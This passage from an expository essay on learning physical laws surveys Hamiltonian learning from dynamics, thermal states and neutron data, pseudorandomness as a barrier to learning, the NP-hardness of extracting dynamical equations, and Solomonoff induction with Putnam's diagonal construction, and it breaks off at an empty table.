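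⟨Y⟩ = sin 2λt.

This curve starts at zero with a slope of 2λ. The experimenter estimates λ by dividing an early value of ⟨Y⟩ by 2t. If λ is 0.5 and t is 0.1, ⟨Y⟩ is 0.0998 and the estimate is 0.499.

The main drawback is the number of measurements needed. An average over N measurements has a random error of about 1/√N, and dividing by 2t magnifies it. At t = 0.1, learning λ to within 0.01 takes about 250,000 measurements. Waiting longer makes the reading more sensitive to λ but also ambiguous. At t = 100, more than sixty different values of λ between −1 and 1 give the same ⟨Y⟩.

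Hundreds of interactions act at once in a chain, but an experimenter can still learn the chain's law one interaction at a time. Each interaction has a corresponding quantity whose initial rate of change is proportional to that interaction's coefficient. If the experimenter prepares the other qubits in random states, the effects of the other interactions cancel on average at first. In 2022 Jeongwan Haah, Robin Kothari and Ewin Tang turned this idea into a method with proven guarantees for large systems.

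Two teams have learned large Hamiltonians in the laboratory. Franceschetto, Pagliaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hamiltonian learning via quantum Zeno effect*, isolated small patches of a quantum processor by rapidly and repeatedly kicking the qubits between them, which almost stops the kicked qubits from changing. Kicking every third qubit in a chain left pairs that evolved nearly independently and could all be measured at the same time. Three such arrangements cover every interaction in the chain. Some interactions with the kicked qubits survive and distort the results for their neighbours, but results from the other arrangements correct for this. On IBM's 127-qubit processor, the team learned the coefficients of a 109-qubit Hamiltonian.

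In *Hamiltonian learning for 300 trapped ion qubits with long-range couplings*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked with 300 electrically charged atoms in which every pair interacts. That gives 44,850 couplings, but the quantum resources needed grew at most in proportion to the number of atoms. Both teams used the method on engineered devices, where people need to check that the interactions are the ones they intended.

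### Learning from a material in thermal equilibrium

Nobody can set the individual spins in an ordinary crystal, but an experimenter can bring the crystal to a known temperature and wait until it settles. It is then in a thermal state, also known as a Gibbs state:

ρ = e^(−βH) / tr(e^(−βH)).

Here β is the inverse temperature, which is larger for colder systems. The formula gives each energy level E a probability proportional to e^(−βE). The denominator, called the partition function, adds up e^(−βE) over all 2ⁿ energy levels so that the probabilities sum to one.

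Bakshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning quantum Hamiltonians at any temperature in polynomial time*, asked whether a learner could efficiently find the Hamiltonian from copies of this state. They assumed that the learner knows the temperature and which interactions might be present, and that each interaction involves only a few qubits and overlaps with only a few others. The learner must estimate every interaction's coefficient, which lies between −1 and 1, to within ε.

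In 2020 Anurag Anshu and colleagues proved that a polynomial number of copies is enough to learn the interactions. Their learner measured the average of each interaction, ⟨E₁⟩, ⟨E₂⟩ and so on, which together determine the coefficients. To find the coefficients, it proposed some values, calculated the averages they would produce, and adjusted the proposal. Calculating those averages meant evaluating the partition function, which for 50 qubits is a sum over 10¹⁵ energy levels. This is intractable in general, even for magnets without quantum effects, and about as hard as computing the material's behaviour from a known law.

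Bakshi and colleagues avoided the partition function by measuring more averages. A single qubit shows why this helps. With the Hamiltonian λZ, the probabilities of finding the spin up and down satisfy

p(up) / p(down) = e^(−2βλ).

The partition function appears in both probabilities and cancels in their ratio, so the learner can measure the ratio and solve for λ. The general version of this relation is

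⟨Q e^(−βH) P e^(βH)⟩ = ⟨PQ⟩,

where P and Q are products of X, Y and Z measurements on a few nearby qubits. The true Hamiltonian satisfies it for every choice of P and Q. The learner can put a proposed Hamiltonian in place of H on the left and check whether the two sides still agree.

To carry out the check, the learner needs to expand the left side into quantities it can measure. The standard expansion is

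e^(−βH) P e^(βH) = P − β[H, P] + (β²/2)[H, [H, P]] − …,

where [A, B] means AB − BA. Interactions that share no qubit with P drop out of [H, P], so the early terms involve only P's surroundings. Each term combines unknown coefficients with averages that the learner can measure. At low temperatures, however, the series needs far too many terms. Bakshi and colleagues replaced it with a shorter polynomial that is accurate for small differences in energy and doesn't grow too fast for large ones. This is good enough because an operation on a few qubits rarely connects states with very different energies.

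The result is a large set of polynomial conditions on the coefficients. Such sets are usually hard to solve, but Bakshi and colleagues proved that every solution here lies close to the true coefficients, using only an algebraic argument about sums of squares. A standard optimization technique converts proofs of that type into efficient algorithms.

With probability at least 99 per cent, their algorithm estimates all m coefficients to within ε, and the copies and time it needs are polynomial in

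m and (1/ε)^(2^(O(β))).

O(β) means at most a constant times β. At any fixed temperature and precision, the algorithm's running time is polynomial in the size of the system. This was a surprise, because a survey had recently raised the possibility that cold thermal states are pseudorandom, which would have explained why nobody had found a fast algorithm. For some other kinds of quantum system, no efficient learner can determine the dynamics or the phase. But the running time depends doubly exponentially on temperature, and Bakshi and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't practical.

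### Lower temperatures at lower cost

*Improved algorithms for learning quantum Hamiltonians, via flat polynomials* (Narayanan, 2024) kept the same approach but used a much shorter polynomial, which reduced the factor to (1/ε)^(O(β²)). *Near-Optimal Learning of Quantum Many-Body Systems from Gibbs and Thermal Metastable States* (Yang, November 2026) reduced it to roughly e^(O(β))/ε² for qubits on a lattice, with a proof generated by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultra. The table compares how the three factors grow for ε = 0.1. Every unspecified constant is set to 1, so the numbers don't predict what any experiment would require.

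| β | Bakshi and colleagues | Narayanan | Yang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 10⁴ | 740 |
| 5 | 10³² | 10²⁵ | 15,000 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰²⁴ | 10¹⁰⁰ | 2.2 million |

The number of copies in Yang's method grows only with the logarithm of the number of qubits, and the running time grows almost in proportion to the number of qubits. Haah, Kothari and Tang proved that the remaining exponential dependence on β is unavoidable in the worst case. *Quantum score matching with applications to learning thermal states* (2026) shows that this dependence appears even when the qubits don't interact. In the single-qubit example at β = 10, a measurement finds the spin up about once in 22,000 tries if λ is 0.5, and about once in 163,000 if λ is 0.6. Almost every measurement gives the same result in both cases, so the learner has to wait for rare events to tell the two laws apart.

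Yang builds on a framework from Bergamaschi's *The stationarity test* (2026). A system in thermal equilibrium does not change, on average, while it stays in contact with surroundings at the same temperature. The learner proposes a Hamiltonian and uses a quantum computer to apply the corresponding kind of contact to a small patch of the system. The averages in the patch stay the same if the proposal is right, and the learner uses any drift to correct the Hamiltonian's coefficients. This involves running the proposed law, but only briefly and on a patch whose size does not depend on the size of the material.

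All these methods need suitable states, but a cold material may take extremely long to reach equilibrium. *Efficient learning of quantum interactions from thermal metastable states* (2026) therefore extends learning to states in which every small region is nearly in equilibrium although the whole system is not. Yang's method also works for these states. The methods also require the learner to start with a list of possible interactions. *Learning the structure of open quantum systems* (2026) gave the first algorithm that uses thermal states to identify which interactions are present, but it works only at high temperatures.

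### Learning from neutrons

Physicists often study a real magnet, which they usually can't connect to a quantum computer, by firing neutrons at it and recording how much energy and momentum the neutrons exchange with the spins. To infer the interactions, they usually simulate a candidate Hamiltonian, compare its predictions with the data, adjust the coefficients and repeat. For large quantum systems, the simulations soon require too much computation.

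Paul, Schuster and Alicea (2026), in *Learning Quantum Hamiltonians from the Dynamical Structure Factor*, found ways to learn the interactions in broad classes of magnets without simulating them. The simplest works at high temperatures, where e^(−βH) is close to 1 − βH. If the term λXX′ couples the X directions of two neighbouring spins, the average product of their X values is approximately −βλ. Neutron data contain these averages, and dividing each one by −β estimates the coupling λ.

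Their paper also uses a pair of spins to show how low temperatures can hide an interaction. Each spin has more energy when it points up, and if both point up, the total energy increases by an additional U. At absolute zero both point down. The measured response involves flipping only one spin at a time, so the data don't depend on U. A strong magnetic field applied sideways changes the energy levels and makes U easy to measure. But some families of Hamiltonians give identical neutron data, and no amount of the same data can identify the true Hamiltonian within such a family. Paul and colleagues tested their methods only on simulated measurements.

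Methods that do rely on simulation can go wrong when the simulation is too simple. Wu, Dahlbom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Spin Hamiltonians from Interacting Magnon Spectra*, created artificial neutron data for a magnet in which the ratio of two couplings was 0.25. They trained a neural network on simulations that used a standard approximation, which ignores how waves in the magnet affect one another. The network inferred a ratio of −0.32, with the wrong sign, from the energies of the main peaks. The wrong couplings still reproduced those energies closely, so checking the fit would not have revealed the mistake. A network trained on a more accurate simulation recovered the couplings of similar magnets to within about 2 per cent.

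The choice of experiment determined what the learner could find out, as it had with the sealed machine. Wu and colleagues also found that the sign of one coupling did not affect neutrons scattered in one plane. In an idealized test, measuring outside that plane reduced the mean squared error of the inferred couplings from 0.077 to 0.000014.

### Knowing the law exactly and still being unable to predict

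Bandyopadhyay, Molteni and colleagues (2026), in *Provable learning separation for predicting time-evolution of quantum many-body systems*, come closest to a formal version of the question whether a limited reasoner can know a law that it can't run. Their learner receives a set of examples, each with three parts:

- a description of the starting state of n qubits;
- a time t, chosen at random between 0 and a maximum T that is polynomial in n;
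- a list of averages for the state at time t, one for each possible interaction.

The learner has to predict the list for new starting states and times, to the PAC standard.

The learner can find the law in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. It keeps only the examples with very short times and random, unentangled starting states. It then averages the relevant measurements and divides by a known number to get each coefficient, just as the slope of ⟨Y⟩ gave λ. A quantum computer can use the learned Hamiltonian to predict the later behaviour, also in polynomial time.

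Making those predictions on an ordinary computer is harder. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues use a family of Hamiltonians that can carry out any quantum computation. Some qubits hold the data, and others act as a clock that tracks the current step. The starting state contains the problem, and after a time proportional to n, the average value of one qubit gives the answer. A learner that could predict this average for every distribution of problems could therefore solve any problem a quantum computer can.

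BQP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time. The computer only has to be right with probability at least two thirds, since repeating the computation makes errors rare. Most researchers believe that BQP contains problems that ordinary computers can't solve in polynomial time. The theorem needs a somewhat stronger conjecture, because its learner also has training data from a quantum system, which might contain information that no ordinary computer could have calculated in polynomial time.

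Theorists represent such help as an advice string. An ordinary computer receives one string of polynomial length for each input length and uses it for all inputs of that length. The string may be arbitrarily hard to produce. The problems the computer can then solve in polynomial time form the class P/poly. The conjecture is that BQP is not contained in P/poly, which means that quantum computers can efficiently solve some problems that an ordinary computer cannot solve in polynomial time even with the best possible advice. One reason to believe it is that quantum computers can factor large numbers efficiently. If the conjecture were false, then for every length of RSA key there would be an advice string of polynomial length that let an ordinary computer efficiently break all keys of that length.

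Under this conjecture, no polynomial-time classical learner can make the required predictions, even if allowed an average error just under 1/48. The coefficients in the hard family come from a fixed list of values at least 0.02 apart, so a learner that estimates each one to within 0.01 can round it to the exact value. It then knows the law exactly but still cannot predict what the system will do. Nobody has proved anything comparable about Rule 30.

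For other Hamiltonians, the learner needs much more precise estimates, because small errors build up over time. An error of 0.001 in the single qubit's λ shifts the angle in sin 2λt by 2 radians at t = 1,000, which makes the prediction useless. The number of examples in the general guarantee therefore grows with the sixth power of T.

The theorem assumes very helpful data. The learner knows which interactions are possible, sees data from enough short times, and gets a whole list of averages for each example. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues call the training step somewhat trivial. Barthe, Yaghubi Rad and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Advantage in Learning Quantum Dynamics via Fourier coefficient extraction*, had studied a harder problem, with only one average per example and a fixed time, which rules out the slope method. Their efficient quantum learner could handle only about log n unknown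 coefficients.

The result also concerns the worst case. Its Hamiltonians are designed to perform computations, and a given magnet may be much easier to predict. Even for these Hamiltonians, the obstacle applies only to ordinary computers. A reasoner with a large, reliable quantum computer could learn the law and use it to simulate the system for the times the theorem covers.

### Predicting simple properties without the law

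*Learning to predict arbitrary quantum processes* (Huang, Chen and Preskill, 2022) takes the opposite approach and aims to predict a process's output without finding its law. The unknown process turns one state of n qubits into another and may run for an exponentially long time. In each experiment, the learner prepares every qubit in one of six simple states at random, lets the process act, and then measures X, Y or Z on each qubit, again at random. The learner can then predict averages that depend on a few qubits at a time. For a fixed allowed error, the number of experiments needed grows only with log n, and training and prediction take polynomial time.

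This works because most of the process's complexity has little effect on a typical input. The final average of a measurement, such as Z on qubit 7, is a weighted sum of measurement averages in the starting state. There are 4ⁿ such averages, from single measurements such as X on qubit 3 to products over all n qubits. In a random starting state of the kind used for training, each qubit has a one-in-three chance of giving a definite value for a particular measurement. Otherwise its average is zero, so a product over ten qubits has a nonzero average in only one of 59,049 cases. The learner ignores products over many qubits and estimates the weights of the rest. For 50 qubits and an error setting of 0.1, it keeps products of up to six qubits. This reduces the number of candidates from 10³⁰ to about 12 billion, and the learner sets most of their weights to zero.

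Huang and colleagues tested the method on simulated chains of up to 50 spins and evolution times of up to a million. After training on 10,000 random states, it also predicted the behaviour of an orderly state in which half the chain pointed down and half up. Some of these chains have a special structure that lets an ordinary computer solve them exactly, so the predictions are easy to check. The tests therefore support the theorem but don't show that the method works where simulation fails.

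This result is consistent with the one by Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, even though an ordinary computer is predicting the outcome of processes too complex for it to simulate. The two results differ in which inputs count. Huang and colleagues require a small error only on average, over inputs whose distribution stays the same when someone rotates any single qubit in certain standard ways. Suppose a process makes the final Z value of one qubit equal to the product of all 50 starting Z values. For a random starting state, the average final Z value is zero unless all 50 qubits have definite Z values, which has a probability of about 10⁻²⁴. A learner that always predicts zero is therefore almost always right. But in the inputs that encode a computation, every qubit starts as a definite up or down. The true answer is then always +1 or −1, so predicting zero is useless.

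The learned weights also apply only to the process that produced the data. To predict the chain's behaviour after twice the time, or in a stronger magnetic field, the learner has to run new experiments and train again. Someone who knows the 591 coefficients can write down the Hamiltonian for the stronger field without new experiments, although computing the resulting behaviour may require a quantum computer.

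## Pseudorandom systems: when limited observers cannot find the law

A reasoner may know all 591 coefficients of a quantum chain and still be unable to compute what the chain will do. Cryptographers design systems with the opposite property. A laptop can run them at millions of steps a second, but someone who sees only the output can't feasibly work out what produced it.

### One-way functions and pseudorandom generators

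A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The standard candidate is multiplying large primes. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a feasible time. More exactly, f is one-way if a computer can calculate f(x) in polynomial time, but every polynomial-time method that receives f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input with that output. "Negligible" means that as the input length n grows, the chance eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on.

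NP-hardness is weaker than one-wayness, because an NP-hard problem may have only a few hard instances, whereas a one-way function must be hard to reverse for almost every input. If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved the converse.

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string (the seed) into a longer string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from fair coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. In 1982 Andrew Yao showed that a generator meets this condition exactly when no polynomial-time algorithm can predict the next bit from the earlier ones noticeably better than by guessing. Such generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. Finzi and colleagues give the everyday example of JAX, numerical software that produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

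An observer of a pseudorandom generator can easily collect enough data to identify its seed. A 128-bit seed has 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. After 150 bits of output, the chance that any wrong seed still fits is about one in four million, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power could find the right one. A computer that tests a billion seeds a second would need up to about 10²² years to find it.

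Finzi and colleagues proved how such output looks to an observer limited to polynomial time. They used their two measures from the cellular automaton tests, time-bounded entropy for apparent randomness and epiplexity for learnable structure. Let G be a generator that stretches k random bits to n bits, and let ε(k) be the largest advantage that any polynomial-time test has. Then

n − 2 − nε(k) < time-bounded entropy ≤ n + c,

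epiplexity ≤ c + nε(k),

where c is a constant, roughly the length of a very short program. Suppose a generator turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits. By Claude Shannon's standard measure, which ignores computing time, the output contains 128 bits of information. To the limited observer it looks like about a million bits of pure noise.

By definition, no efficient test can distinguish a pseudorandom generator's output from coin flips, so no efficient program can regularly compress that output by even 20 bits. Any compression method can shorten at most about one in a million strings of coin flips by that much. If an efficient program regularly did so for the generator's output, an observer could tell the output from coin flips by running the program and checking whether it saved 20 bits.

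The theorem applies even to an observer who has the generator's code. The code produces samples easily, but the two measures also require a program to calculate the probability of any string, and to do that the program would have to determine whether any seed produces the string. The best efficient description therefore treats the output as coin flips.

Chaotic systems are easier to learn about than good pseudorandom generators, whose long-run statistics are the same as those of coin flips. In a chaotic system, a learner can still find useful long-run averages, such as those of the climate.

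### Hidden laws, hidden keys and hidden initial conditions

A generator's code is a law, and its seed is part of the initial condition. When the code is public and the seed is secret, the observer may know the law perfectly but still be unable to predict the next bit. This is like knowing the laws that a gas's molecules obey but not the molecules' starting positions.

The secret seed can also prevent the observer from identifying the law. Suppose two generators are public, and one has produced a long string. No efficient test distinguishes either generator's output from coin flips, so none can distinguish the two generators' outputs from each other. Someone who learned the seed could run both programs on it and see which one produces the string.

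In other systems the secret is part of the law. One example is a sealed box that encrypts any message with a built-in key. The key stays the same for every message, much like a constant of nature. Physicists can measure the strength of gravity a little better each time, and a slightly wrong value gives slightly wrong orbits. But with a good cipher, a key that is wrong in a single bit gives results unrelated to the right ones, so the experimenter gets no sign of being close. Cryptographers can build boxes, called pseudorandom functions, whose response to a new message stays unpredictable even after an experimenter has chosen and tested any polynomial number of other messages.

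### Predicting a black hole

Some physicists suspect that black holes are similarly hard to learn. Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes slowly evaporate, apparently destroying the information about what fell in. Quantum mechanics doesn't allow this loss, because an isolated system evolves reversibly. One proposal is that Hawking's calculation leaves out information that would take too much computation to extract. If so, no observer with limited computing power should be able to learn a black hole's full evolution.

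Yang and Engelhardt (2023), in *The Complexity of Learning (Pseudo)random Dynamics of Black Holes*, proved this for a simplified model that also applies to other chaotic systems. They represent the evolution by a reversible operation U on n qubits. They draw U from a pseudorandom family, which means that an efficient quantum circuit can carry out U, but no polynomial-time quantum experiment can distinguish it from a completely random operation. The learner has a quantum computer and proceeds as follows:

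1. It sends states of its choice through U, as many times as polynomial time allows, and can plan each experiment using the results of earlier ones.
2. It builds a model of U and then loses access to U.
3. It receives one copy of a new random-looking state and must produce the state that U would turn it into.

The score is the fidelity, which is 1 if the prediction matches the true state and 0 if a single measurement can always tell them apart. Yang and Engelhardt proved that the average fidelity stays below 1 by a fixed amount, however large the system is. If U is completely random, even unlimited computing power doesn't help a learner that makes far fewer than (d/log d)² experiments, where d = 2ⁿ. For 50 qubits, that is roughly 10²⁷ experiments.

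The learner may still do better than guessing. Yang and Engelhardt wanted to show only that its prediction must be noticeably wrong, and they didn't look for the best possible score. They also point out that simple quantities remain predictable. Huang and colleagues' method for predicting averages over a few qubits works even when the process is exponentially complex. A physicist could therefore predict many ordinary measurements correctly and still get the full state wrong, as the proposed explanation of Hawking's result requires.

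The task is hard because the learner doesn't know which U the system follows. If the learner already knew U and U were efficient, the learner could apply it. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out deriving a black hole's evolution from a theory of quantum gravity instead of learning it from experiments on the black hole. Yang and Engelhardt call their model a toy because it omits many features of gravity, and they assume that black holes behave pseudorandomly.

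### Phases of matter that no efficient experiment can recognise

Pseudorandom operations can also hide large-scale properties that physicists usually want to measure. One is topological order, a pattern of quantum correlations that extends across a whole material and doesn't show up in any small region. The standard example is the toric code, a state that can protect data in a quantum computer.

Physicists usually assign two states to the same phase of matter if a shallow circuit of local operations turns one into the other. Such a circuit has few layers, so it can't carry information far or create or destroy order across the whole system. Schuster, Haferkamp and Huang (2024) showed in *Random unitaries in extremely low depth* that these circuits can still look completely random. They divide a line of n qubits into patches, each slightly larger than log n, and apply a pseudorandom operation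 to each pair of neighbouring patches. A second layer does the same to overlapping pairs, shifted by one patch.

Suppose we apply a circuit of this kind to a toric code state and another to a state with no order. Neither circuit changes the phase, so the first resulting state has topological order and the second doesn't. But no efficient experiment can distinguish either one from a random state, so none can determine which has topological order.

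Shallow classical circuits can't look random in this way. Changing the first input bit changes only nearby output bits, and an observer can see this by comparing two runs. A quantum circuit can hide the same information because many measurements on a patch are incompatible, and the observer will almost certainly choose ones that reveal nothing.

An experimenter who can run the system backwards has a great advantage. Suppose she wants to know whether a circuit contains only local interactions or also some weak long-range ones. She runs the circuit forwards, disturbs one qubit, and runs the circuit backwards. If all interactions are local, a distant qubit returns exactly to its original state, so any change in it means there is a long-range interaction. Schuster and colleagues proved that experiments limited to running the circuit forwards can't answer this question efficiently.

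*Hardness of recognizing phases of matter* (Schuster, Kufel and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to many other phases, including those in which a system breaks a symmetry, as a magnet does when its spins align. The time needed to recognise the phase grows exponentially with ξ, the distance over which the circuit scrambles information, so it exceeds every polynomial in n once ξ grows faster than log n.

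Their result even covers classical systems. Suppose a row of spins is either all up or all down, with equal probability. We add a random bit for each spin, divide the row into patches, and scramble each patch with a secret pseudorandom permutation, a reversible rule that replaces each string of bits with another. The spins encoded in distant patches still agree, so the long-range order survives. Someone with the permutations can undo them and see this order, but the bits look like coin flips to anyone else.

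| Hidden property | Type of system | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Topological order | quantum states made by shallow local circuits | knowing the circuit |
| Long-range interactions | shallow quantum circuits | running the circuit backwards |
| Broken symmetry | quantum states with a discrete symmetry, such as swapping up and down | knowing the circuit |
| Broken symmetry | classical spins mixed with random bits | knowing the permutations |

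The quantum results assume that quantum computers can't quickly solve the learning with errors problem, which is to recover a secret list of numbers from many linear equations whose answers are slightly wrong. In March 2026, Schuster, Kufel and colleagues called this assumption widely accepted.

They also acknowledge that liquids, solids and magnets are easy to recognise. Their hard quantum states are the lowest-energy states of unusual Hamiltonians, in which a single interaction can involve a number of qubits proportional to ξ. In most materials, interactions involve only a few particles, and nobody knows whether such materials can have phases that are equally hard to recognise.

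### A logic puzzle inside a law of motion

In these examples, someone has deliberately scrambled the system. *Extracting dynamical equations from experimental data is NP-hard* (Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf, 2010) studies an observer whose data seem perfect. The observer has a "snapshot", a record of how every possible starting state has changed by a given moment, and must find an unchanging law that would produce it.

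In the classical version, which is easier to describe, the system has a finite number of states and jumps between them at random. Its law is a matrix L of jump rates, and the snapshot after one unit of time is the matrix P = e^L, whose entries are the probabilities of ending in each state. For the law to be valid, no rate for jumping from one state to another may be negative, and the probabilities must always add up to one.

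To recover L, the observer takes the logarithm of P, but a matrix can have many logarithms. Imagine a wheel that appears to have turned a third of the way round anticlockwise between two photographs. It may instead have turned two thirds of the way clockwise, or made any number of extra turns. The probabilities in P can contain many independent patterns that rotate like wheels, and each adds its own whole number m to the possible logarithms:

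L = L₀ + m₁A₁ + m₂A₂ + …

L₀ is one logarithm, and each A adds one full turn to one pattern. All these candidates reproduce the snapshot exactly, but most contain negative jump rates. The observer has to find a combination of whole numbers that leaves no rate negative.

Cubitt and colleagues turned this choice into a logic puzzle called 1-in-3-SAT. It resembles 3-SAT, the puzzle of switches and rules, except that exactly one of the three switches that a rule names must be on. Solving it is NP-hard. In their construction, each switch corresponds to one rotating pattern, with m = 1 for on and m = 0 for off. For each rule, certain jump rates are proportional to

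m₁ + m₂ + m₃ − 1/2 and 3/2 − (m₁ + m₂ + m₃).

The first rate is negative if all three switches are off, and the second is negative if two or more are on, so both are valid only if exactly one switch is on. Other rates, proportional to m + 1/2 and 7/6 − m, restrict each m to 0 or 1. Cubitt and colleagues made all the remaining jump rates large and positive, so those rates impose no further restrictions.

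A valid law therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who could always find the law efficiently could solve every puzzle of this type efficiently. A puzzle with 100 switches and 100 rules has 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings but fits into a system of at most 1,200 states. The argument still holds when measurements have small errors, and a similar proof works for quantum systems. The argument also settled a question about classical systems that mathematicians had studied since 1937, by showing that no efficient general test for such a law exists unless P = NP.

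### Would measuring more often help?

Cubitt and colleagues conclude that no amount of data makes the problem tractable in general. Their argument about additional snapshots works for those taken at whole multiples of the original interval, because every candidate law predicts the same result at those times. The laws' predictions differ at shorter intervals.

In the puzzle systems, a pattern turns either a third of the way round in one direction (m = 0) or two thirds in the other (m = 1). Halfway through the interval, it has turned a sixth one way or a third the other, so the two cases are half a turn apart. One extra snapshot at that moment would show the setting of every switch. The puzzle is still hard, because calculating that snapshot from the rules would require the solution. Only an experimenter with the actual system can obtain the snapshot, by measurement.

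More generally, if no pattern turns as much as half a circle between snapshots, the experimenter has only one logarithm to consider. To choose a short enough interval, the experimenter must know a limit on how fast the system can change. Without that limit, whatever interval the experimenter chooses, a faster system could encode the same puzzle. Many physical systems have such a limit. In the 50-qubit chain, if none of the 591 coefficients exceeds 1 in size, no pattern turns faster than 1,182 radians per unit of time, and an interval of 0.0026 is short enough.

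As with the early-slope method of learning a Hamiltonian, shorter intervals require more measurements. Halving the interval takes about four times as many, so the number of measurements grows only polynomially as the interval shrinks.

NP-hardness is also weak evidence about typical systems. In a longer paper, *The Complexity of Relating Quantum Channels to Master Equations*, Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf (2009) showed that the problem is tractable when the number of states is fixed. They add that trying the first few logarithms is often enough in practice, but leave open how hard the average case is. The cryptographic results do cover typical cases, because almost every key or circuit in a pseudorandom family is hard to learn. But people designed those families to be hard, and the proofs don't show how common such systems are in nature.

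### Why known physics is learnable

Cubitt and colleagues ended their 2010 paper by asking why the systems physicists meet are so much easier to analyse, and whether a general principle rules out the intractable ones. A possible answer comes from *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016), which tries to explain the success of neural networks. There are 2^(2ⁿ) yes-or-no functions of n yes-or-no inputs, and describing a typical one takes about 2ⁿ bits, which is more than the number of atoms in the universe when n is above 260. Lin and colleagues argue that the functions of interest in physics are far simpler, because physical laws tend to be local and symmetric and involve only low powers of a few variables.

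These properties greatly reduce the number of coefficients needed to describe the 50-qubit chain's Hamiltonian. With no restrictions, it could have 4⁵⁰ coefficients, or about 10³⁰. If only neighbours interact, the number falls to 591. If the interactions are also the same all along the chain, 12 are enough.

Even a short law can be impossible to learn, as the code of a pseudorandom generator shows. Locality and symmetry don't guarantee that a law can be learned either. The circuits of Schuster, Kufel and colleagues are local and symmetric, and one version repeats the same operations along the whole line. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) raises the related objection that knowing the useful functions are rare and simple doesn't explain how a neural network finds the ones that, for example, recognise a dog from pixels.

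Locality helps most when experimenters can take a system apart. If they could stop a pseudorandom circuit after each elementary operation, they could learn those operations one at a time. Similarly, an encrypted laptop's output may look random to everyone without the key, but the laptop consists of transistors that obey ordinary physics, and an engineer can study one transistor on a bench. Some existing systems are therefore infeasible to learn from outside, even though their basic laws are well known.

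Another answer, suggested in *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016), is that people may describe the world in local steps at increasing scales because their brains consist largely of local connections. This could explain which patterns people notice first, but not why the resulting laws correctly predict the results of new experiments.

A stronger version holds that observers could exist only in a world they can partly learn. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, argues that a finite agent can learn only if the world allows coarse-graining (treating many different observations as the same), because raw observations almost never repeat. For example, a camera with 100 black-or-white pixels can produce about 10³⁰ images. If all were equally likely, the chance of a repeat among a billion images would be less than one in a trillion.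 Without grouping images, an agent could not notice that one kind of event follows another.

Li's speculative argument, which isn't about evolution, suggests an evolutionary one. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection favours them only where learning improves survival. Creatures that ask why the world is learnable should therefore expect to find regularities in it. This explains regularities in food, predators and falling rocks well, but it explains those in atoms and galaxies much less well, because our ancestors could survive without knowing quantum mechanics or general relativity. Evolution would have worked just as well if the everyday rules rested on microscopic laws that nobody could discover.

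Locality explains more, because the small experiments it makes possible also work on parts of the world that never mattered to our ancestors. But it does not explain why the basic laws are local.

The known laws are also a biased sample, since they are the ones people managed to find. A pseudorandom process in nature would probably look like noise. If the results of quantum measurements came from a good generator with a hidden seed, physicists could still learn the probabilities of the results, but no feasible test could distinguish the results from chance. Experiments on entangled particles imply that such a generator would have to coordinate results in distant places.

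## A sequence built to defeat its predictor: why no computable learner masters every law

With unlimited time, an observer could find the seed of a pseudorandom generator by trying every seed, but a computer still couldn't learn every law. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed how to take any computer program that makes predictions and build a sequence that the program never learns to predict, although a definite rule generates the sequence. Solomonoff induction, the ideal method that Yudkowsky used as his benchmark, escapes this argument only because no computer can carry it out.

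### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964. Observations arrive as a sequence of 0s and 1s, and every program is a hypothesis with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is its length in bits. To predict the next bit, the method finds every program whose output begins with the bits seen so far, adds up the weights of those that continue with 0 and of those that continue with 1, and compares the two totals. Suppose the sequence so far is 010101 and only two programs fit, a 10-bit program that continues with 0 and a 15-bit program that continues with 1. The shorter program has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight, so the method gives 0 a probability of 32/33, or about 97 per cent. Programs that calculate probabilities can represent laws that involve chance.

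If the true law is a program of K bits, it is one of the method's hypotheses and has a weight of 2⁻ᴷ. If the law also involves no chance, the product of the probabilities the method gives to the bits that actually occur never falls below 2⁻ᴷ. Each time the method gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, this product at least halves, so that can happen at most K times. With a 1,000-bit law, the method makes at most 1,000 such mistakes in an infinite sequence.

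A similar bound covers laws with chance. At each step, take the difference between the method's probability that the next bit is 1 and the law's, and square it. The expected total of these squared errors over all time is at most

(ln 2 / 2) × K ≈ 0.347 K,

or about 347 for a 1,000-bit law. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) writes the bound as minus half the natural logarithm of the law's weight, which comes to the same thing. The figure in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) is twice as large because it adds up the errors for both possible values of the next bit. Since the total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero.

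No computer can carry out the method because some programs print 010101 and then run forever without printing anything else, and Turing's result about stopping implies that no procedure can recognise all of them. As a computer runs more programs for longer, the total weight it finds for a sequence can only rise. But a prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so it can rise or fall, and nobody can tell how close the current value is to the final one.

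A computer can, however, apply the same weighting to a finite list of predictors. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a general bound which implies that a mixture of 1,024 predictors with equal starting weights does almost as well as the best of them on any sequence. Recording the data using the mixture's predictions takes at most 10 more bits than using the best predictor's, however long the sequence is.

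### Putnam's construction

Putnam's target was the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to define once and for all how strongly any evidence confirms any hypothesis. Putnam argued that a good definition would have to meet two conditions. It should eventually detect every computable pattern, since scientists could, and a computer should be able to calculate it. To show that no predictor can do both, take any computable predictor and build a sequence as follows:

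1. Run the predictor on the sequence so far, which is empty at the start.
2. If it gives 1 a probability above one half, write 0. Otherwise, write 1.
3. Return to the first step with the longer sequence.

Here are the results for three simple predictors:

| Predictor's guess for the next bit | Sequence that defeats it |
|---|---|
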